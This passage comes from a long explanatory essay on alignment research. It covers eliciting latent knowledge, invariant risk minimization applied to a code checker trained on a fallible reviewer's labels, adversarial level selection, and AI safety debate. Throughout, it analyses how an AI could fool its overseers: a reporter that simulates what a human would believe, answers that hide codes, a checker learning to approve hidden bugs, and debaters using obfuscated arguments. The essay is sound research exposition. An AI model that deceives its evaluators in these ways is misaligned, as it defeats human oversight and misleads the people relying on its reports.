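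Some models also learned a broader rule than they needed. "Choose A in math problems" would have earned full reward, but Qwen2.5-1.5B also raised its rate of choosing A on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 77%, without any training on such questions. Researchers have seen something similar in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more generally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. That would make sense if the broad trait is easier to learn than the narrow one, though they searched only a limited range of training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) presents a more skeptical view. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment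 almost at once, but this effect depended largely on response length.

A bias toward broad rules would help developers if the rule were "be honest", but it works against them if the rule is "choose A".

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives detailed reasons to doubt that simplicity will favor honesty. It describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes a camera's view and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. A plan might end with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor may have had to represent the swap to predict that video.

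The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it only on situations in which people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would fit:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. This corresponds to "report Y".
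- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. This is an evaluation simulator, and corresponds to "report H".

Christiano and colleagues conclude that a penalty on complexity could favor the simulator over the translator if the predictor is large enough. The translator may seem simpler because it only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator's length can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on people. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents atoms, fields, or something with no human name, the translation could become very long.

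They then consider penalizing computation time. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a translator could look up the result, while a simulator would have to infer it from the video. This fails if the training questions are easy for a person, because imitating that person would then take little computation, while searching a huge predictor might take a lot. They found this counterexample less conclusive, and left open whether a carefully chosen dataset could keep the translator faster.

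Developers could also penalize a reporter for waiting for the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. But a thief might first tamper with the camera and then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. In that case, the predictor can determine that a person will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the diamond is safe. A reporter will be faster than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has determined either that the diamond is safe or that a person will believe it is.

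The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, then held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. The table shows two penalties from the original report, followed by two from the contest.

| Penalize a reporter that... | Why this might favor the translator | Counterexample |
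|---|---|---|
| Works with many different predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and answer with nonsense if it finds another |
| Gives answers that conflict across similar situations | A simulator reports tampering only where a person could see it | A simulator could also work out which conflicts people can detect, and avoid those |
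| Changes its answer sharply after a small change in the predictor's state | A simulator's answer flips at the moment when tampering stops being visible | The state may work like sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning, so an honest answer would flip too |
| Gives answers that don't help another AI with its task | True answers carry useful information about the predictor's state | A simulator could hide a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check |

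Several contestants proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually improving predictors. A small predictor might be easy to translate, and each later reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of representing the world. Even if the new representation has little influence at first, the reporter needs a separate translation for it, and adding a simulation of a person may be shorter than adding that translation.

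These arguments are about the worst case, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if it fails for any plausible predictor, regardless of how likely that predictor is. They show that simplicity does not guarantee an honest reporter, but they do not show that real training usually produces a dishonest one. Most of the counterexamples also require the simulator to be simpler or faster than the translator, and researchers would have to measure actual networks to find out whether it is.

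### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris and colleagues accept that some mistakes are too systematic for a model to ignore, so they try to make the intended rule easier to learn. During training, each prompt includes a description of the evaluator who will score the answer. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model has learned to answer as the described evaluator would want, and that this rule extends to an evaluator never described in training.

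One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing that always had a slant. Each training prompt named the slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the test prompts used a new label, "UNBIASED". An automated judge rated 64.8% of the model's paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with randomly shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness that the slanted data caused without them.

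In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while approving it earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and a label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the label was set to 0%. Average false approvals fell from 47.9% with unlabeled training to 21.6%, and average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, but three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

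This second result is weaker evidence for the learning bias than it might appear. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than approving it, so the training data already contained distinguishing cases with the right reward, and the labels identified them. The model then had to extend a pattern from fairly strict evaluators to a completely strict one. If every available reviewer misses the same bug, the code checker has no comparable cases to learn from.

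The Alignment Research Center had considered a closely related method, in which developers train on a series of better and better evaluators and hope the model extrapolates to the truth. The model might extrapolate only to a somewhat better evaluator who can still be fooled. If each example has a label for its evaluator, the simplest rule may be to predict what the data look like for each label, and a model following that rule could behave badly when given a label that never appeared in training. In the code example, the label "a perfect reviewer approved this" might lead the model to predict what people write about perfect reviewers.

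### What the view assumes, and how to measure it

The learning bias can single out the intended goal only if, of all the rules that fit, that goal has the shortest description in the learner's own terms. For the goal to be strictly identifiable, training must also pick the shortest rule every time. If training only tends to pick it, the odds in favor of the intended goal are 2^k, which may be good enough in practice, but training could still pick the look-alike.

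The qualifier "in the learner's own terms" matters because a concept that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which image models, given two equally predictive features, typically favored the one that was easier to read from the network before training. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a related result for very simple networks, where the weights left by pretraining change which solution further training tends to reach.

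Whether training labels match a model's beliefs can also matter more than whether they are true. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to give some false answers and then admit it, in the hope that they would become more honest in general. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, labeling its admissions by the truth largely eliminated the spread of honesty, while labeling them by what the model believed restored much of it. For the code checker, this suggests that even perfect labels could teach the wrong lesson if they concern bugs the model cannot recognize.

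The design of the network may not help the code checker either. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that transformers, the design behind most language models, are better suited to natural language than to code and poorly suited to learning algorithms. Predicting a reviewer's opinion is partly a language problem, so the design could favor H over Y. But they trained their models from scratch, and pretraining might reverse this.

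Nobody can yet calculate which rule is shorter for a given network. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers have no precise way to compare the biases of different designs except by experiment. But they can estimate description lengths with prequential coding, in which a model predicts each label before learning from it. The total cost is

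L = Σ −log₂ p(label i, given the earlier examples).

If a rule suits the model, the model soon learns to predict its labels, so the rule's total stays low. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) used description length to compare candidate rules directly. To do the same for the code checker, developers could collect code of all four kinds, including code with bugs that they know about but the reviewer misses. They would then train one copy of the model on labels that follow Y and another on labels that follow H.

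Suppose the first copy assigns four successive labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Encoding them takes 1.55 bits in total. If the second copy assigns its labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, encoding them takes 3.06 bits. Rule Y is then about 1.5 bits shorter, which gives it odds of nearly 3 to 1. A real test would use thousands of labels and would subtract the bits that each label still takes after learning levels off, because *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) attributes only the excess to the rule itself.

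The developers would then train a third copy on plain code alone and see which rule it follows on the distinguishing cases. If the third copy consistently followed the shorter rule across many models and reviewers, the measurement would be a useful predictor. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gives some reason to expect this. It used description lengths in GPT-2 to measure how easily a model can extract a feature, and found that reinforcement learning favors features that are easier to extract.

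Repeating the measurement on larger and larger models would also test the main disagreement. If knowledge makes the truth simpler, the advantage of Y should grow with the model. If Christiano and colleagues' concern is right, the advantage should eventually shrink and become negative, because the model's concepts would move away from human ones while its representation of the reviewer stayed about the same size. In weak-to-strong training, larger models copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which favors the optimistic view. But those mistakes came from a small language model, and the same trend has not yet been shown for human reviewers' mistakes.

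## The view that varied training situations will single out the intended goal

Developers could train in situations so varied that only a system pursuing the intended goal would do well in all of them, rather than rely on a learning bias to choose among the rules that fit their data. The CoinRun experiments give this view some support, since the agent learned to go for the coin once the coin's position varied. The theory behind this view comes from invariant learning, which looks for relations between inputs and labels that stay the same when other things change.

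*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training photos, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network can do well using only the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cow photos from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another country do. The link between cows and grass then varies by country, while a cow's shape goes with the label "cow" everywhere. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards this clue that shape is the more reliable feature.

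### Keeping only what holds everywhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the idea into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. A researcher collects data in several environments, tries different sets of input variables as predictors of the label, and keeps every set that predicts equally well in all the environments. With high probability, the set of true causes survives this test, because a cause keeps its effect when other things change. Any variable that appears in every surviving set is therefore very likely a true cause.

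The procedure suits a table with a few meaningful columns better than a photo or a computer program. With 20 variables there are already about a million sets to try, and a single pixel or character doesn't cause anything by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let the learner construct its own features. In invariant risk minimization (IRM), a function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the learner must

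minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best possible classifier on Φ in each environment separately.

A learner that uses the landscape cannot meet the second condition, since the best weight to put on grass differs between the two countries.

Solving this exactly is very hard, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. The practical version, called IRMv1, fixes the classifier and adds a penalty:

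minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number that multiplies all the answers. If the slope isn't zero in some environment, making all the answers slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error there, so the shared classifier is not the best one for that environment. λ sets how heavily a nonzero slope counts.

### An example with two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with a target T that has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

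- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
- T = X₁ + noise with variance σ².
- X₂ = T + noise with variance 1.

σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best weights for predicting T in each environment, with the average squared error in parentheses.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 (error 10) | 1 (error 20) |
| X₂ only | 0.952 (error 0.95) | 0.976 (error 0.98) |
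| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 (error 0.91) | 0.048 and 0.952 (error 0.95) |

Ordinary training pools the data and relies heavily on X₂, because that greatly reduces the error. But if someone set X₂ to a million regardless of T, the predictions would be off by more than 900,000. Only a model fitted to X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments.

The second environment is what breaks the tie. Take any rule of the form aX₁ + bX₂. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment exactly when

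σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

In a single environment, a curve of values for a and b satisfies this equation. If it holds for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the expression in parentheses and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 always predicts zero and has twice the error of the rule with a = 1. The data and the assumption of invariance therefore identify X₁ as the right predictor, although it fits the training data far worse than X₂.

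### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general theorem for linear problems. The target must be a weighted sum of some stable features plus independent noise that averages zero. The learner sees d numbers, which mix the stable features with unstable ones, and some linear formula must be able to recover the stable features from them. Let r be the number of independent directions that the learner's features keep. Suppose there are more than

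d − r + d/r

training environments, and they differ from one another in enough independent ways (a condition called linear general position). Then any features with a single best classifier in all of the training environments also have one in every possible environment.

With d = 100 and r = 20, the theorem requires at least 86 environments. Two random halves of one dataset would count as one environment, because they have the same distribution. The formula often overstates the number needed. In the example above, it gives four environments when two are enough. "Every possible environment" here includes only those in which the average value of the target, given its direct causes, stays the same. Almost anything else may change.

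Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that in a simple classification problem, the IRM solution uses only stable features if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest error relies on unstable ones. A solution that uses only unstable features can even satisfy the IRM condition and have a lower training error than the best stable predictor.

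This can happen with only two unstable features. Suppose a company scores its code for comments and formatting. Correct code averages 1 for comments and 3 for formatting, while broken code averages −1 and −3. At a second company, the averages are 3 and 1 for correct code, and −3 and −1 for broken code. Neither score has the same relation to correctness at both companies, but their sum does, averaging 4 for correct code and −4 for broken code at each. If the scores are equally spread out at both companies, the sum appears to be a stable feature.

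A third company, where correct code averages 1 on both scores, would rule out the sum, because the sum would average only 2 there. No other weighted combination of the two scores would pass at all three companies either. But real code has many more than two unstable features, and developers are unlikely to have more environments than features.

### Rules that change outside the training environments

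The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers only linear problems, and neural networks are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a nonlinear learner can satisfy the IRMv1 penalty almost perfectly and still fail. They construct a rule that uses only stable features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. Suppose there are 1,000 unstable features, and the rule switches when an example is about 22% farther from the average of its environment than a typical example is. Then the rule differs from the ideal one on at most about 3 in 100 trillion training examples, so no realistic amount of training data could reveal the difference.

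In an environment far enough from all the training environments, this rule behaves almost exactly like one learned by ordinary training. If the unstable features become misleading there, the rule can be wrong more than 95% of the time. Developers could prevent this by collecting environments that cover nearly everything the system might encounter, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then work about as well.

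Like Friedl and colleagues' proofs, this shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. A rule that switches takes longer to describe than one that always uses the stable features, so a learning bias toward simplicity could exclude it. The developers would then be relying on that bias as well as on varied environments.

### Identifiable but too hard to find

Even when only one rule is stable across the environments, finding it may take too long. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which exactly one direction in the data is both stable and predictive. An exhaustive search finds it from a reasonable number of examples. But no polynomial-time algorithm can find it from the same data if a related problem, finding a few relevant variables hidden among many others, is as hard as they assume. The result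 holds with as few as two environments.

Exhaustive search is practical only for small problems. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000. In simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues stress that their hardness result is about the worst case, and they list conditions that make the search easy, such as when the correlation between the unstable features and the label changes visibly from one environment to the next.

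They measure how much the environments differ with a separation parameter, γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between two environments in the average of any single unstable feature. If the environments differ only in how the label affects the unstable features, and there is no difference in that effect, then no amount of data can identify the stable ones. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

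k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where k is the number of stable dimensions out of d, and E is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, but doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different codebases could therefore teach a code checker more than many similar ones.

The formula assumes that the environments together disturb every unstable direction, which requires at least d − k + 1 environments. A large γ does not guarantee this, because one feature could change a lot while the others stay the same. The simulations used fewer than d − k + 1 environments, but diversity still mattered greatly. The method picked the right features 20% of the time when γ was 0.1, no better than chance when choosing 4 out of 20, and always picked the right ones when γ was 0.6.

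### How the practical version performs

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which uses images of handwritten digits. The network must classify each digit as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The digit's color predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, color predicts the label only 10% of the time.

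*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) compared IRMv1 with ordinary training on this test and three other image datasets. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on text. One task was to identify people's professions from short biographies. The person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but never in the test.

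| Test | What changes | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Color reverses | 30.9% | 64.7% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | Color reverses | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Biographies | Gender reverses | 43.4% | 78.8% |
| PACS | Style of picture | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| VLCS | Source of photos | 57.7% | 58.4% |

IRMv1 does much better than ordinary training when experimenters make one misleading feature vary between the training environments and then reverse it in the test data. It makes little difference on PACS and VLCS, where the pictures change in less controlled ways. Grunenwald and colleagues also planted misleading features in three other text datasets, and IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 7 to 58 percentage points. It was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ordinary training on data like the training data, because it stopped using features that were useful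 there. When the two training environments did not differ, it did no better than ordinary training.

These text experiments trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model. A larger network has more ways to satisfy the penalty without ignoring the misleading features. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that the IRMv1 penalty must be small whenever the total training error is small, so a network large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly will pass the test for invariance, whichever features it uses. They also found that IRMv1 recovered the stable features less accurately as the training environments became more alike.

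A stable predictor can also be the wrong thing to look for if some causes of the label are unobserved. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which T = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but the only observed inputs are C₂ and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise. X does not cause T, but it carries information about the missing C₁. If every source of randomness has variance 1, the best prediction from C₂ alone has an average squared error of 2, and adding X reduces this to 1.5. But if a disturbance adds noise with variance 16 to X, the error of the rule that uses X rises to 5.5, so neither choice is best in every environment. If the average of C₁ changes, the relation between C₂ and T also changes, so even a true cause can fail a test for invariance.

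This could easily affect a code checker. Whether code is correct may depend on what the customer asked for, which the checker might not see.

### When the reviewer writes every label

None of these papers applies its theorems to an evaluator who makes systematic mistakes. The argument that follows is an inference from their results, not a published theorem.

Invariant learning looks for a stable relation between the input and the label in the data. Suppose the developers train the code checker on beginners' exercises and on code from past security failures, and the same reviewer labels both. Because the reviewer writes every label, the label is H, the reviewer's verdict, not Y, the code's actual correctness.

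| | Beginners' exercises | Security failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly correct | 45% | 40% |
| Plainly broken | 45% | 25% |
| Hidden bug | 5% | 25% |
| Odd but right | 5% | 10% |
| Share of correct code labeled "correct" | 90% | 80% |
| Share of broken code labeled "correct" | 10% | 50% |
| Share labeled "correct" when the reviewer would approve | 100% | 100% |
| Share labeled "correct" when the reviewer would reject | 0% | 0% |

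The relation between Y and the label changes between the two environments, but the relation between H and the label does not. A method that keeps only stable relations would therefore reject "report Y" and select "report H", the evaluation simulator. The method would be working as designed, because the reviewer's verdict is the direct cause of the label. More environments would only add evidence against "report Y".

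Ordinary training on these labels would also tend to produce an evaluation simulator, as Friedl and colleagues proved for mistakes that a model can learn to predict. If there were only a few such mistakes, a preference for simple rules might still favor "report Y". But with enough data, a strict test for invariance rejects Y even if hidden bugs are rare, as long as they are more common in one environment than in another. If neither environment contained any hidden-bug or odd-but-right code, both rules would pass and remain tied.

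Using a different reviewer in each environment would help somewhat. If one reviewer overlooks memory errors and another overlooks timing errors, neither reviewer's habits predict the labels in every environment. But if all the reviewers overlook a bug, they label the code "correct" in every environment, so that mistake looks perfectly stable.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, concedes that there was only limited evidence that it beats ordinary training, but argues that agreement across situations is a better sign of truth than probability. A language model might say that Berlin is the capital of France if its training text repeated this often enough, whereas a person could check with friends, newspapers and an encyclopedia. Lopez-Paz suggests asking a model the same question from several perspectives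 and keeping what the answers have in common. This could expose mistakes that depend on the question's wording, but not mistakes that run through all of the model's training text. Finding those requires other models, outside documents or experiments. Similarly, the developers of a code checker need labels from sources that do not share the reviewer's blind spots.

Varied environments therefore help against an evaluator's mistakes only if some of them contain distinguishing cases with labels from such a source. For code, the labels might come from crashes, successful attacks or mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. Suppose the reviewer labels only plainly correct and plainly broken code, and the security failures from the table get their true labels from what happened when people ran the code. In both environments, all of the correct code and none of the broken code is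 then labeled "correct", so "report Y" passes. Of the code the reviewer would approve, 100% is labeled "correct" in the first environment but only 62% (40 out of 65) in the second, so "report H" fails.

Adding the true labels while keeping the reviewer's mistaken ones would not be enough. If the beginners' exercises still included hidden bugs labeled "correct", the relation between Y and the label would again differ between the environments. Both rules would then fail, and the method would not favor the intended one.

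### Letting an adversary choose the training situations

Developers may have true labels for distinguishing cases but too few of them to affect ordinary training much. Minimax regret training, the method described earlier in which an adversary picks the levels that the agent handles worst, is designed for this problem. Besides proving their guarantee for it, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three computer-generated mazes:

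- A mouse must find a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The look-alike goal is to reach the corner.
- The mouse must find cheese that usually lies on a dish. The look-alike goal is to reach the dish.
- The mouse must collect keys and use them to open chests. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent with the look-alike goal collects more keys than it can use.

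The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying pool from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried a pool with none. Ordinary training on random levels taught the right goal in the first and third mazes only when about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while about 1% was enough in the second. In the first maze, every tested version of minimax regret training taught the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower rates.

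The simplest adversary can only replay levels that have already come up, so it can't help if none of them is a distinguishing level. A more advanced adversary also edits levels to make new ones. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese away from its usual place, the agent could learn the right goal even if the original levels included no distinguishing ones.

The adversary also needs a measure of how much better the agent could have done. When the best possible score was calculated exactly, the more advanced adversary prevented the failure in all three mazes as long as the supply contained any distinguishing levels. In practice, developers usually have to estimate that score, for example from the agent's best attempt so far. This estimate worked badly in the maze with keys and chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate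 was too low and the adversary missed the levels that mattered. The advanced adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that levels exposing the look-alike goal are available for training and have the right rewards, but not that the developers know what that goal is or which levels expose it. A simulated maze meets both assumptions because the program that generates a level stores the cheese's location. The researchers acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in unusual situations, which are the ones an adversary searches for.

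If the code checker's reward came only from the reviewer's verdicts, the second assumption would fail and the adversary would work against the intended goal. An honest checker would lose reward on hidden bugs, so the adversary would keep supplying them until the checker learned to approve code that contained them.

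## The view that debate rewards only honest answers

Debate also relies on an adversary, but this one tries to show a weaker judge where an answer goes wrong. The judge's verdict determines the reward. Supporters hope that false answers will lose even on questions the judge could not settle alone, because an opponent can expose a lie one step at a time.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They expect this to hold in some settings but perhaps not in others. They argue that where it holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible.

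### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

The two models, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person reads the exchange and picks a winner. The rules let both models give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, the developers can use the answers without running debates.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. That can be enough if both debaters are skilled, because each will attack the other's weakest point.

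Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many lie below 500 and how many above, and the two counts must add up to 170. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that range in half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime. Sixty rounds would be enough for about a billion billion numbers.

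The general result uses ideas from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be the judge's verdict given a question q and whatever the debaters have said about it, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

- A judge working alone can settle q only if H(q) is right.
- If one model supplies evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) = 1?" An example is whether a puzzle has a solution, which may be hard to find but easy to check.
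- If an opponent replies with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y?" For the code checker, x might be an explanation of why the code works and y an input that supposedly breaks it.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

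They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable facts.

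### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For example, when Alice gives a false count of primes, Bob has to know which half of the range she has miscounted. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* what happened when people played the game with realistic limits.

Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop most of the many tricks their dishonest debaters found. For instance, they introduced cross-examination to prevent a debater from using a word in one sense early on and in another later. The opponent can question a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued, and then quote any inconsistency to the judge.

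They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that quick tests show to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

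Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably learn to reject this particular argument. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked much like honest ones. Their recipe starts with any answer, true or false:

1. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
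2. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
3. Defend the claim in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, a debater with a false answer has probably collected several false claims that sound reasonable, which makes the answer easy to defend.

The honest debater can't simply point out that the argument is long and fragile, because honest arguments can be too. If an argument has 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

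The same thing could happen with code. Suppose both models can tell from experience that a program with 100 modules has a bug, but neither can locate it. Alice claims that every module works, and Bob has to dispute one of them. If he guesses, he picks a working module 99 times out of 100 and loses.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. The debater with the correct answer then has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument may be far too long to produce, even if the model's own reasoning was short.

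### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if his later estimates, or the human judge at the end, show that she was right, and the reward grows with the size of his error.

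Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice will usually pick a true claim, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore earns very little from an argument that would usually have won under the original rules.

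But Bob could give the same estimates if all ten claims were true. Each would again be off by only 0.1, yet together they would imply that Alice's conclusion was certainly false, so she would earn little for a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that arguments be stable. Suppose someone changes the true answers to the smaller questions at random, so that each has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

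P(the overall conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

In the example with ten claims, picking one at random and making it false gives each claim a 0.1 chance of being wrong but always changes the conclusion, so ρ must be at least 10. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. The paper's first version, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and joined the paper to correct it.

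The corrected theorem has two parts, for debates with d levels:

- If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/256 per debate. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, a good Bob can limit her average reward to about 0.6/256. The developers could therefore use that average to judge whether training had worked.

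Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. Alice loses if she has only a fragile argument for a true answer, so debate rejects some true answers, but this doesn't make it accept false ones. Two other limits affect safety more directly. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so individual false answers may still win. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it doesn't show that training would find him. His size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level, and this factor is about a billion for q = 10.

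### A debate that penalizes fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on the number of levels d, a limit ρ on fragility, and a rule for combining the answers to smaller questions, such as a majority vote. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
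2. She splits it into q smaller questions and answers each one. She loses at once if her answers, combined by the agreed rule, don't give her answer to the main question.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the smaller answers. She loses if the result is above ρ.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller questions at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate moves to that question and returns to step 2.
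5. After d levels, the human judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Li and colleagues explain the calculation with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject correctly support it. Suppose the claim is false but Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support it. In reality at most half do, so she has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If Bob picks one of the papers she cites at random, he catches her with a probability of at least

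(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Now suppose she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. If she has misreported just one of them, the majority disappears, but checking one of the 50 at random would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object that the argument is fragile instead.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of smaller answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each smaller answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

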